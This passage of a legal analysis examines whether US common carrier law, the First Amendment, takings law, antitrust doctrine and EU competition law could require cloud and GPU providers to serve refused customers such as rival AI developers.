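The division between telecommunications and information services became a national controversy because of net neutrality, the principle that a company selling internet access should not block or discriminate against lawful content and services. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes the FCC's repeated reversals. The FCC adopted rules in 2010, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the main ones in 2014 because the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017, and restored it in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and 2017 decisions by deferring to the FCC, as courts did until the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

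The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was the first to interpret the definitions for itself. In January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, it held that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules. The opinion, which appears as *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), depends on the statutory phrase "offering of a capability". The FCC had argued that a broadband company merely connects its customers to Netflix or Facebook, which provide the information service. The court answered that a company qualifies if it offers customers the ability to handle information, even if it handles none itself, and that broadband gives them at least the ability to retrieve what others have stored.

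The FCC objected that telephone service would then be an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from the person at the other end. The court replied that a telephone company transmits thoughts from a speaker's mind, while a broadband customer interacts with data stored in a tangible form on a computer. It also relied on *Computer II*, which had treated interaction with stored information as an enhanced service, and on a statement in the 1996 Act favouring an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

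Four public-interest groups that had defended the rules in court chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that they considered the political climate too hostile.

Cloud companies are even further from carrier status than broadband companies. The Sixth Circuit listed cloud storage, cloud computing and machine learning among the services that everyone agreed were information services. It took that list from the FCC's 2024 order, so even a commission that wanted to regulate broadband as common carriage had left the cloud out. The classification of cloud computing was not in dispute, so the passage would not bind a later court. But the statute supports the same conclusion,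 because its definition of an information service includes storing and processing information.

Under the Sixth Circuit's reading of the Act, a company that rents out servers offers a capability for processing information, whoever writes the software. Supporters of FCC action therefore can't rely on the argument that an IaaS provider only supplies machines and the customer does the processing, although that argument would have been reasonable under the FCC's reading.

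The FCC might still be able to regulate a small part of the business. Some cloud companies sell private network links between a customer's offices and the cloud company's data centres. If a company offered such a link to the public without the servers, the service would be close to plain transmission. Regulating these links would do little to help the web forum or the biology start-up, which need the servers.

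Werbach wanted the FCC to take up the question it had put aside in 1971. He suggested rules lighter than full common carriage, covering connectivity, reliability, customers' control of their data, and disclosure of how providers manage their networks. When he wrote, courts still deferred to the FCC on such matters. A duty to serve, or a nondiscrimination rule strong enough to amount to one, would now need an act of Congress.

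### The NARUC test

A company's classification under the Communications Act depends on both what it sells and how it sells it, because a telecommunications service must be available to the public. To assess how a company sells, courts use two 1976 D.C. Circuit decisions, both called *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC* and usually shortened to *NARUC I* and *NARUC II*. The "holding out" test described earlier comes from these decisions. Under that test, a company that chooses its customers and terms case by case is not a common carrier.

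*NARUC I* concerned operators of mobile radio systems for businesses such as taxi and delivery firms. The court first asked whether any law compelled the operators to serve everyone, and found none. It then asked whether the nature of the business gave reason to expect them to do so anyway. It thought not, because operators would have fairly stable clients on longer contracts and would want to select each new one. The court added that a service can be common carriage even if only a small part of the population has a use for it.

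Self-service cloud, which anyone with a payment card can rent at a listed price, meets this test fairly well. Providers do suspend some accounts, but Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, argues that social media platforms come close to the traditional definition because they make individual decisions in only a tiny fraction of cases. The argument is stronger for cloud providers, which have far fewer occasions to look at what their customers publish.

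GPUs complicate this even for self-service customers, because providers often set a new account's GPU limit low, or at zero, and ask the customer to apply for more. If staff consider each application on its merits, the provider is making individual decisions about the chips that AI developers want most, but if software grants increases by a fixed rule, such as one based on payment history, it is still serving the public on standard terms.

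Selling access to an AI cluster through negotiated contracts resembles the radio business in *NARUC I*. The provider would be a private carrier because it chooses among customers, not because only a few dozen companies could use the cluster. A neocloud that earned nearly all its revenue from a few long contracts of this kind would be a private carrier for nearly all its business.

Yoo doubts that common carriage suits such products, whatever their legal status. He argues that it works best when the product is a commodity, it connects simply to other products, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is already complete, and demand for each firm's output is steady. Basic storage meets some of these conditions, but large GPU clusters meet hardly any because chip generations change quickly and providers are still building. Yoo's conditions are advice to legislators, and courts do not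 apply them as a test.

### Ohio's suit against Google

A state can try the common law instead of the federal statute. In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a county court to declare Google Search a common carrier and a public utility, alleging that Google favoured its own products in search results. According to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*, the complaint cited a study, whose method Google disputed, in which about 65% of searches ended without a click to another company. Yost's complaint was about fair ranking, so he was seeking something closer to a nondiscrimination rule than a duty to accept customers.

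In May 2022 Judge James Schuck refused to dismiss the common carrier claim against Google, a decision that the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) presented as a breakthrough. He dismissed the public utility claim because, according to The Real Deal Press' *Delaware County judge allows part of case against Google to proceed*, he saw no underlying legal right to internet search like the right people have to rubbish collection.

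After both sides had gathered evidence, the same judge ruled for Google in August 2025. According to Jones Day (2025), the law firm that represented Google, he found that Google Search does not transport people or property for hire and does not provide its results indifferently. He therefore did not rule on Google's First Amendment arguments or its claim that federal law overrides Ohio's. In *Google Search Isn't a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, Goldman (2025) called the suit an attempt at censorship and predicted similar attempts to control generative AI.

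Yost appealed within two weeks and lost. On June 8, 2026, the Ohio Court of Appeals held that Google Search fails both parts of the state's traditional test for common carriers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). Judge Andrew King added that the courts were not the place to address the state's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio's Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function* (2026).

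A cloud company would find it harder than Google to argue that it does not serve customers indifferently. Google told the court that a search engine has to discriminate because its purpose is to rank some pages above others. A company renting out servers cannot make that argument, but it would probably still avoid common carrier status because a carrier must transport something. Data does travel to and from a data centre, much of the way over other companies' networks, but the customer is mainly paying for what happens to the data there. That makes the provider more like the grain warehouses in *Munn* than like a railway, and *Munn* upheld a regulation that a legislature had passed. Ohio's decisions do not bind other states, but they suggest how a cautious court would respond if asked to extend carrier law without legislation.

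State utility commissions are in a similar position to the FCC. Their statutes generally list the industries they cover, such as electricity, gas, water and telephones, so a commission that wanted to supervise cloud companies would usually need its legislature to grant it that authority first.

A state legislature has more freedom. The Congressional Research Service notes that California, Washington and New York already have their own net neutrality rules. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state regulation in an area where it has no authority. By the same reasoning, the FCC could not easily stop a state from regulating the cloud. Section 230 of the Communications Act might, because it protects online services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable, and it overrides inconsistent state law. A cloud company that dropped the web forum over its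 content would rely on this protection, but the protection would be much less useful to a company that refused a rival developer to protect its own models. Providers would also argue that one state cannot set rules for a national business, which raises a separate constitutional question about interstate commerce.

### Why a "right to compute" does not bind providers

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits the government's power to restrict people from owning and using computing resources for lawful purposes, but it does not give anyone a right to rent a server. A restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is the standard courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights.

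The Act restricts only the government. A Montana customer could not invoke it against Amazon for closing an account, though owners of private GPU clusters could invoke it against a Montana county that banned the clusters. The First Amendment has the same limit, which is why a social network can delete posts that the state could not ban.

A cloud company might use a law of this kind to challenge a duty to serve. It could argue that an order to accept certain customers restricts the lawful use of computing resources it owns. The argument would be most useful against a county or a state agency, because a later Montana legislature could impose a duty to serve by statute and exempt that duty from the Act.

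### Would a duty to serve violate the First Amendment?

Justice Clarence Thomas did much to revive the common carrier argument in April 2021, when the Supreme Court disposed of a case about whether President Trump could block critics on Twitter. The case had become moot when Trump left office. In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Thomas suggested that some digital platforms resemble common carriers, or places of public accommodation such as inns and theatres, closely enough that legislatures might be able to limit their right to exclude people. He did not say that platforms were already common carriers.

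The Florida and Texas laws date from the same year. Florida's law restricted large platforms' ability to remove political candidates and news organisations. It defined a platform as a service that gives multiple users computer access to a server, which could arguably have covered a cloud host. The Texas law barred the largest social media platforms from removing users or posts because of their viewpoint.

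In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messages and payment services. The majority also said that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed like Facebook's is producing its own expressive work, as a newspaper editor does. Under the First Amendment, it said, a state may not alter that selection to achieve a better balance of views. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, complained that the majority had not answered the states' common carrier argument.

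Whether *Moody* protects a cloud company depends on whether renting out processors is expression at all. The best argument that it isn't starts from the fact that the company produces no finished work of its own. Amazon Web Services does not arrange its customers' websites into a feed, and a patient who visits a hospital's site does not know who owns the servers. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds, because hosting a recruiter did not make the school a speaker. Volokh, writing before *Moody*, uses that case and others to argue that a platform may have to host content even though it keeps the right to choose what it recommends. He compares hosting to telephone service, where Verizon cannot cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting line and nobody thinks Verizon endorses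 the Klan as a result.

On the other side, a cloud company can argue that it supplies the means of publication, and that the state may not force it to spread a message it finds repugnant. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire driver cover the state motto on his licence plate, although few people would have taken it for his own opinion. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in a 2017 dissent on the D.C. Circuit that internet access companies have a right to choose what they carry, and that the government cannot override it without showing that a company has market power. This argument would be most likely to succeed for a cloud company that publishes and enforces a policy against extremist content.

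The argument that renting out computing power is not expression is stronger for IaaS, where the provider usually neither sees nor shapes what its customers say. It is weaker at higher levels of the cloud. A company that sells access to its own AI model has trained that model to answer some requests and decline others, so an order to answer every lawful request would come much closer to dictating speech. Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is anyone's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of the case.

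The four applicants would also raise different constitutional disputes. The provider could plausibly object to a message only in the web forum's case. Refusing the rival developer would express only a desire to beat a competitor, and refusing the biology start-up or the anonymous customer would be a judgment about risk. Most courts would see a duty to serve those three as ordinary economic regulation.

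Even if a court found that cloud hosting involved some expression, a well-drafted duty to serve could survive a First Amendment challenge. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court accepted that cable companies were speakers but upheld a law that made them carry local television stations. The law did not depend on what the stations said, and Congress had shown that it served an important interest in preserving those stations. A court could uphold a duty to serve all lawful customers on similar grounds. A law that protected only conservative forums, or only progressive ones, would fail. Volokh accepts that a rule against viewpoint discrimination must not itself favour a viewpoint.

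Volokh also considers whether Congress could encourage companies to accept common carrier status instead of requiring it. Section 230 protects online services from most liability for what their users publish. Congress might keep that protection only for functions that a company agrees to run as a common carrier. The value of this offer to a cloud company would depend on how often people would otherwise sue it over its customers' content.

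### Would it take the provider's property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Providers could argue that a duty to serve takes part of their data centres. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable box on her building was a taking, however little space the box used. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was also a taking.

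The Court distinguished the farms from a shopping centre, which has already invited the public in. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), it had found no taking when California made a mall admit people collecting signatures. A self-service cloud is much more like the mall, and its customers run software on the provider's machines without bringing any equipment. A rule that let a rival install its own servers in a hyperscaler's building would be legally riskier. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC order that made telephone companies house competitors' equipment, because the statute had not clearly authorised the FCC to take property.

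Price is likely to matter more than access. Customers would still pay a provider that had a duty to serve them, and a provider that received its normal rate would find it hard to show a loss. If the state also set the rate, it would have to follow the long-standing rule for utilities that a regulator may limit profits but may not set prices so low that they confiscate the investment. The hardest case would be an order to rent out GPUs that a hyperscaler had reserved for training its own models. The company would say it had lost a product launch as well as machine time. Courts usually measure compensation by the market value of what the government took, so a fair rental price might satisfy even that claim.

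## Could a refused customer win under US antitrust law?

Antitrust law already covers cloud companies, so a refused customer can sue without waiting for Congress or a regulator. The claim would usually rest on Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolise any part of interstate trade. The customer must prove that the provider has monopoly power in some market, and that it gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct rather than simply by having a better product. It is legal to have a monopoly and to charge monopoly prices. US courts seldom count a refusal to deal as anticompetitive conduct, so few such suits succeed.

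### Why the law starts from freedom to choose

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a private business may choose whom it deals with. A monopolist has the same freedom, with few exceptions. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), Judge Friedland of the Ninth Circuit repeats three reasons the Supreme Court has given for this. First, a firm has less incentive to build something valuable if it must share it, and its rivals have less incentive to build their own. Second, a court that orders sharing has to set the price, quantity and other terms, which judges are poorly equipped to do. Third, competitors who must negotiate with each other may collude.

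All three reasons apply to GPUs. A hyperscaler that had to rent its best training cluster to a rival AI developer might build a smaller one. A judge would have to decide how many GPUs the rival gets, for how many months and at what price. To negotiate the contract, the developer would have to tell a competitor when it planned to train its next model and roughly how large it would be.

### How the exceptions arose

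Lawyers usually trace the essential facilities doctrine to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), although the Supreme Court did not use the phrase there. Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, and a group of fourteen had acquired the bridges, the ferry and the terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi. The Court ordered the group to admit any other railway as a co-owner on reasonable terms, or to let it use the crossings on the same terms as the owners. The defendants had combined to buy the crossings, so the case is less useful to a customer refused by a single company that built its own data centres.

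*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) involved a refusal by a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchises expired, some towns decided to run their own distribution systems and needed wholesale power. Otter Tail refused to sell them any or to carry power to them from other suppliers over its transmission lines. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the company had used its control of the lines to destroy competition for the towns' business. The case is the best Supreme Court precedent for an AI developer because Otter Tail already carried power for other customers. A hyperscaler likewise rents GPUs to the public and would be denying one applicant a service it sells to others.

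The test that courts still use comes from *MCI Communications v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls, but it could reach its customers' telephones only through local networks that AT&T owned, and AT&T would not make all the connections MCI needed. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for MCI on that point and set out four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
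2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Two years later, the Supreme Court took a different approach and looked at what the refusal cost the firm that refused. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It demanded a larger share of the proceeds and ended the arrangement when its smaller rival said no. It then refused to sell lift tickets to the rival, even at full retail price. The Court upheld a jury's verdict against the company. Ending an arrangement that was presumably profitable suggested that the company was giving up money in the short term to weaken a competitor.

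The Court sharply narrowed these exceptions in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a law firm that bought service from one of them alleged that Verizon had filled the competitor's orders late. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of Section 2. Verizon had never voluntarily sold the services, so its reluctance to provide them did not show that it was sacrificing profit. The Court also said that the essential facilities doctrine, which it has never endorsed, serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. If Congress let a regulator order access to cloud compute, refused developers might therefore lose what remains of their antitrust claim.

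### How courts apply the tests now

AliveCor, a medical technology company, made an app feature that detected episodes of irregular heartbeat from Apple Watch data. In 2018 Apple changed the algorithm that calculated heart rates during exercise and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data with outside developers. AliveCor's feature no longer worked reliably, and around the same time Apple released its own heart-rhythm feature. On appeal, Apple did not dispute that it had a monopoly over such apps on its watch, so only its conduct was at issue.

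The Ninth Circuit treated that conduct as a refusal to deal and ruled for Apple. AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied. Its essential facilities claim failed because Apple's own feature did not use the withheld data, and Apple gave outside developers the data its feature did use. AliveCor objected that competitors could build only a worse product with this data, but Judge Friedland answered that the doctrine requires nondiscriminatory access to what is essential, not access to whatever would help a competitor most.

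*Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, calls the Ninth Circuit's recognition of even this limited version of the doctrine "troubling", because other courts accept only one exception, which requires a profitable past relationship. The disagreement matters for cloud companies because the Ninth Circuit covers Washington State and California, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters.

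Courts treat a refusal differently when it is part of a wider campaign. In the Fourth Circuit case *NTE Carolinas II LLC v. Duke Energy Carolinas LLC* (2024), Duke had close to 90% of the wholesale electricity market in the Carolinas. NTE, a new competitor, planned an efficient power plant and needed Duke's lines to deliver the power. It also hoped to win Duke's customer Fayetteville, a city that could change supplier from 2024. In 2019 Duke ended the plant's connection agreement and marked the plant as "canceled" on a public list that customers and investors consulted. Duke also offered Fayetteville a discount on the power the city had already contracted to buy up to 2024, if it renewed its contract.

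An example from NTE's expert shows how such a discount could defeat a cheaper competitor. From 2024, when NTE could compete for the customer, it would charge $6.65 per unit of capacity each month and Duke would charge $7.37. But only Duke could cut the price for 2021 to 2023, from $9.64 to $7.14. Over the twelve years, a customer who switched to NTE would pay an average of $7.40, against $7.31 for one who stayed with Duke.

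The trial judge tested each of Duke's acts separately, found each one lawful, and reasoned that lawful acts could not add up to a violation. The appeals court reversed because a jury could see the acts as one scheme to keep NTE out. It expressly left open whether ending the connection agreement would have broken the law by itself, according to Carolina Journal's *Appeals Court rules against Duke Energy in competition for Fayetteville’s business*. In January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Review Duke Energy Antitrust Suit* (2026).

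The Ninth and Fourth Circuits both apply the refusal-to-deal test when the plaintiff complains only of a refusal, so they do not really disagree. A hyperscaler that turned away an AI developer and did nothing more would benefit from *AliveCor*. If it also offered the developer's customers a discount on their existing cloud bills for switching to its own models, its conduct would look more like Duke's.

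Amazon has already faced a claim of this kind from Subspace, which ran a network that reduced delays in online games. Subspace's largest customer was Epic Games, whose game Fortnite ran on Amazon Web Services. According to A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026), Subspace alleged that Epic wanted to use Subspace's network in more regions, but that Amazon delayed the extra connections, eventually declined to make them, and steered Epic towards its own connection product. Subspace lost the Epic contract and dissolved.

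In December 2025 Judge Tana Lin, of the federal court for the Western District of Washington, found that Subspace had adequately alleged a refusal to deal under *Aspen Skiing*, but dismissed its antitrust claims against Amazon. She found that Amazon's alleged 40% share of the cloud market in 2022 was too small to show that it was dangerously close to a monopoly, because Subspace had not adequately explained why other cloud companies could not expand. She also found that Subspace had not alleged a specific intent to monopolise. She let Subspace continue with a state-law claim that Amazon had wrongfully interfered with its business relationships.

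Subspace then redrafted its complaint to claim a narrower market, the hosting of competitive real-time multiplayer games. In April 2026 it was opposing a motion to dismiss that version, according to MLex's *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026).

### The rival developer's claim

Suppose a hyperscaler with its own AI models refuses to rent a large block of GPUs to a rival developer, and the developer sues under the *MCI* test.

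Monopoly control is the hardest element to prove. The three main hyperscalers together have most of the worldwide market, but US courts generally do not add up the shares of companies that act independently. Judge Lin thought a 40% share was too small even for a claim of attempted monopolisation. The developer would therefore try to define a smaller market, perhaps one for clusters large enough to train a leading model, but several companies can supply those.

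The developer might instead propose a market limited to one provider's cloud, arguing that its data and software tie it there. The Ninth Circuit accepts such a market only under four conditions, which Judge Lin applied to Subspace. Customers must not generally have known of the restriction when they chose the provider, they must have been unable to work out the long-run cost without great effort, and switching must be expensive. Ordinary evidence of which products customers treat as substitutes must also not contradict the proposed market. Subspace had adequately alleged only that switching was expensive. An AI developer with its own lawyers and engineers would struggle to show that it had not understood what it was buying, and a developer applying for its first account is not locked in.

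The developer must also show that it could not reasonably duplicate the facility or find it elsewhere. Large AI developers rent from several providers, and some build their own data centres. A small developer cannot afford to build, but it would probably still lose if a neocloud offered it similar chips at a higher price. Judge Douglas Ginsburg and others, quoted by Wong-Ervin and colleagues, argue that determined rivals usually find a way around a supposedly essential technology. They add that data is easier to work around than a physical structure, and a data centre with its own power supply is a physical structure. If chips or electricity became so scarce that no other provider could take new customers, the developer would have a much stronger case on this element.

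A flat refusal satisfies the denial element. A hyperscaler could instead offer a long wait, a low GPU limit, or ordinary servers in place of a connected cluster. *AliveCor* would help the hyperscaler argue that this is enough access. But Apple withheld data that its own feature did not use, whereas a hyperscaler may train its own models on the same kind of cluster it withholds. The developer could then argue that it wants only the input its competitor uses.

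Whether access is feasible depends on spare capacity. A company that advertises GPUs for rent can hardly claim that renting them is technically impossible, but it can claim that paying customers or its own researchers are using them all. In *City of Anaheim v. Southern California Edison* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled against cities that wanted space on a transmission line that Edison was using to import cheap power. A court would likewise be unlikely to make a hyperscaler interrupt its own training run.

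A developer cut off by a hyperscaler after years of business could instead rely on *Aspen Skiing*, as Subspace did, and argue that the provider gave up profitable rentals to hurt a competitor. That argument often fails when GPUs are scarce. A hyperscaler with a waiting list can rent the same chips to the next customer at the same price, so it loses no income by refusing. A profit sacrifice would therefore be hardest to prove when the developer had the fewest alternatives.

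A refused customer would also have to show harm to competition, as a recent case about food ingredients illustrates. The makers of David protein bars bought the only producer of EPG, a plant-based fat substitute, which then stopped supplying three other food companies. The three sued in *OWN Your Hunger v. Rahal*, and a New York federal court dismissed their claims in February 2026. As Wong-Ervin and colleagues explain, the plaintiffs had not alleged that less EPG would be produced, and they had not defined the markets for the finished foods. A hyperscaler that moved GPUs from its rental business to its own research could likewise argue that the same number of GPUs remained in use. A developer that lost access to those GPUs would have to prove harm to competition among AI models, which is difficult while several strong companies sell them.

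### Customers who do not compete with the provider

The essential facilities doctrine protects only rivals, so it cannot help the web forum, the biology start-up or the anonymous customer. The rest of Section 2 offers them little more, because it protects competition. A hyperscaler that drops a forum because of its politics may hurt the forum badly, but it gains no power over any market. Parler, which did not compete with Amazon's cloud business, based its antitrust suit on an alleged agreement between Amazon and Twitter.

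Some of these customers might argue that they compete with a hyperscaler's other businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns YouTube and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. A forum that hosts videos, or a start-up that designs proteins for medicines, could call itself a rival of the group that owns Google Cloud. It would still face every obstacle that the AI developer faces, and would find it harder than the developer would to show that Google refused it to protect those businesses.

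People who only use a refused company's products are even further removed from the refusal. The plaintiff in *Trinko* was such a customer, and three justices would have rejected the case for that reason alone. A group of ChatGPT users has sued Microsoft, claiming that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California threw out their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

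Antitrust law therefore does little to restrain a provider that refuses the biology start-up on safety grounds. A provider that gives the same reason for refusing a competitor takes a greater risk, because a court may look at its motives. On the day Duke accused NTE of breaching their agreement, one Duke official wrote to another, "breach! breach! punt em!" A hyperscaler would face similar trouble if it cited safety in its letter to the developer while its executives wrote to each other about delaying the developer's next model.

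### Should the law separate two kinds of refusal?

*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) argues that courts have made refusal-to-deal cases nearly impossible to win by applying one standard to two different situations. Its example is a company that has built an expensive satellite network and is the only seller of fast internet access in rural areas. In a primary refusal, the company protects its existing monopoly by stopping rivals from using its satellites to sell internet access. In a secondary refusal, the company also sells internet telephone calls, and it gains a new monopoly over calls by blocking other companies' calling services from its network.

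A duty to deal in the primary case would take away much of the reward for launching the satellites. Hovenkamp would exempt such refusals from antitrust law unless another body of law, such as patent law or industry regulation, denies the company the right to exclude rivals. In the secondary case, a duty to deal would let the company keep its monopoly over internet access and only prevent it from extending that monopoly to calls. He would treat a refusal in this case like tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. A plaintiff would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market, but would not have to meet today's much stricter test. He thinks the lower courts could adopt most of this approach without contradicting the Supreme Court.

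A company that wanted to rent GPUs in bulk and resell them as a competing cloud would be challenging a primary refusal, and would lose. The rival AI developer appears to face a secondary refusal, because it competes with the hyperscaler in models and not in cloud compute. If so, it would not have to prove that the hyperscaler had sacrificed profit.

The developer would still need to show that the hyperscaler dominates the cloud market. In a tying case that Wong-Ervin and colleagues discuss, two hospitals complained that the pharmacy chain CVS made them use a company it owned to administer a drug discount programme. CVS had about a third of the contracts between hospitals and pharmacies under that programme. The court dismissed the suit because the hospitals could contract with other pharmacies. A hyperscaler with a similar market share would argue that the developer could use another cloud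 provider.

The comparison with tying also may not fit model training. In *AliveCor*, Friedland cited Hovenkamp's own article against the plaintiff, for his point that the comparison fails when a competitor needs the defendant's help to build its product. The calling companies in the satellite example had finished products and needed only a way to reach subscribers. A developer with a finished model that wants to offer it to a hyperscaler's customers is in much the same position. A developer that needs GPUs to train its model is asking for help to build it, but it would pay for that help as other customers do, which weakens the charge of free-riding.

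Like the Supreme Court, opponents of forced sharing worry that it weakens investment and makes judges set prices, and they raise other objections. Wong-Ervin and colleagues cite the economist Dennis Carlton, who argues that firms already have reasons to deal with each other whenever it would be efficient. They also warn that companies will avoid working together if they may never be able to stop.

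Carlton's efficiency argument excludes by assumption the case that worries supporters of a duty to deal, where a refusal is profitable because it protects the provider's own products. The investment argument is stronger, even for secondary refusals. A hyperscaler that had to rent GPUs to a rival would still collect the rent, but it may have built the cluster partly to get ahead with its own models.

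The price would be easier to set for standard GPUs than for a cluster designed for one customer. A court could order the hyperscaler to sell the developer standard GPUs at the published price, much as the mountain owner in *Aspen Skiing* could have sold lift tickets at the retail rate. A custom cluster has no published price, so the judge would have to write the contract, which the Supreme Court refused to do in the *Express Cases*, and then supervise it for years as chips aged and electricity prices changed.

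## Does European law give customers a right to cloud access?

No European law requires a cloud company to accept every lawful customer. An AI developer refused service has a better chance under EU competition law than under US antitrust law, because a 2025 judgment made it easier to challenge a dominant company that has opened its platform to others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appears ready to apply special rules for the largest digital companies to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Those rules would mainly help customers who want to leave a cloud provider or use several.

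### The *Bronner* conditions

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. A company can be dominant with a smaller market share than a US monopoly claim usually requires. In 2003 an EU court upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant as a buyer of travel agents' services in Britain, with a share of just under 40%. No hyperscaler has half of the worldwide cloud market, so a customer refused service might still have to argue that the relevant market is narrower.

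The customer must then show that the refusal was an abuse. The classic test comes from *Oscar Bronner v. Mediaprint* (1998), a case about newspapers. Bronner's company published *Der Standard*, which had less than 4% of Austria's daily circulation. Mediaprint, whose papers had nearly half, ran the only nationwide scheme for delivering newspapers to homes early in the morning. Bronner offered to pay for delivery and Mediaprint refused. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, said the refusal would be an abuse only if it met all of these conditions:

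1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant in the market where the applicant sells its product.
2. The dominant company has no objective justification.
3. The service is indispensable to the applicant's business, because no actual or potential substitute exists.

A refusal that only raises an AI developer's costs or delays its next model would not meet the first condition. The second allows a provider to refuse for reasons such as unpaid bills or a real lack of capacity.

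Bronner's case failed on the third condition. *Der Standard* could reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. It was not enough that a paper of its size could not afford its own delivery scheme. Bronner would have had to show that a second scheme would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. By the same standard, a small AI developer would have to show that a second large GPU cluster would be uneconomic even for a company with a hyperscaler's volume of business, not just that the developer itself cannot afford a data centre. That is implausible while several companies are building such clusters.

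The law firm Linklaters attributes the strictness of this test to respect for freedom of contract and property rights. The Court of Justice has limited the test in several later cases. One of them, *Slovak Telekom* (2021), takes the opposite position to the US ruling in *Trinko*. Where telecommunications law already obliges a company to give competitors access, those competitors do not have to prove in a competition case that the access is indispensable. A statutory duty to rent out cloud compute could therefore strengthen a competition claim in Europe but weaken one in the United States.

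### How *Android Auto* relaxed the test

Google's Android Auto lets drivers use some of their phone's apps on the car's screen. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, its app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused, later citing security and the resources needed to write a new template, the standard software that lets a type of app run on Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million, and an Italian court hearing Google's appeal asked the Court of Justice how to apply *Bronner*.

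In its February 2025 judgment, the Court held that an applicant need not prove the platform is indispensable if the dominant company developed it for other businesses to use, and not solely for its own business. It can be enough that the platform makes the applicant's product more attractive to consumers, provided the refusal is capable of harming competition. JuicePass had stayed in business without Android Auto, but the Court said this did not by itself prove the refusal was harmless.

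The Court accepted that a company may refuse access that would endanger the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or that is technically impossible for other reasons. Otherwise, the company must develop what the applicant needs within a reasonable time, and may ask for an appropriate financial contribution.

The judgment broadly followed the opinion of Advocate General Laila Medina, which Linklaters had criticised before the Court ruled. Medina reasoned that forced access does not discourage investment in a platform that benefits from having more apps. Linklaters argued that platforms can be open to varying degrees, and that more apps do not always make a better platform. The delivery network in *Bronner* was itself partly open, since Mediaprint already delivered one of another publisher's newspapers as part of a package that included printing.

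### Rented clouds and reserved chips

A public cloud fits the description of an open platform better than Android Auto does. Hyperscalers build IaaS and PaaS to rent to outsiders, and they publish prices and instructions for anyone to use. If a dominant provider refused an AI developer the GPUs it rents to everyone else, the *Android Auto* ruling would probably apply, and the developer would not have to prove that it couldn't get them elsewhere.

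If a hyperscaler has built a cluster solely to train its own models, a developer seeking access would have to meet all the *Bronner* conditions, because the company has never offered the cluster to the public.

Many chips fall between these cases. Google used the first generation of its AI chips, called TPUs, only for its own services, and began renting out the second. A provider may also move GPUs between customers and its own researchers as demand changes. The test in *Android Auto* depends on why the company developed the platform, but "platform" could mean the individual cluster or the whole cloud business. If courts looked at each cluster, a hyperscaler could protect its best chips from access claims by reserving them for its own use from the start.

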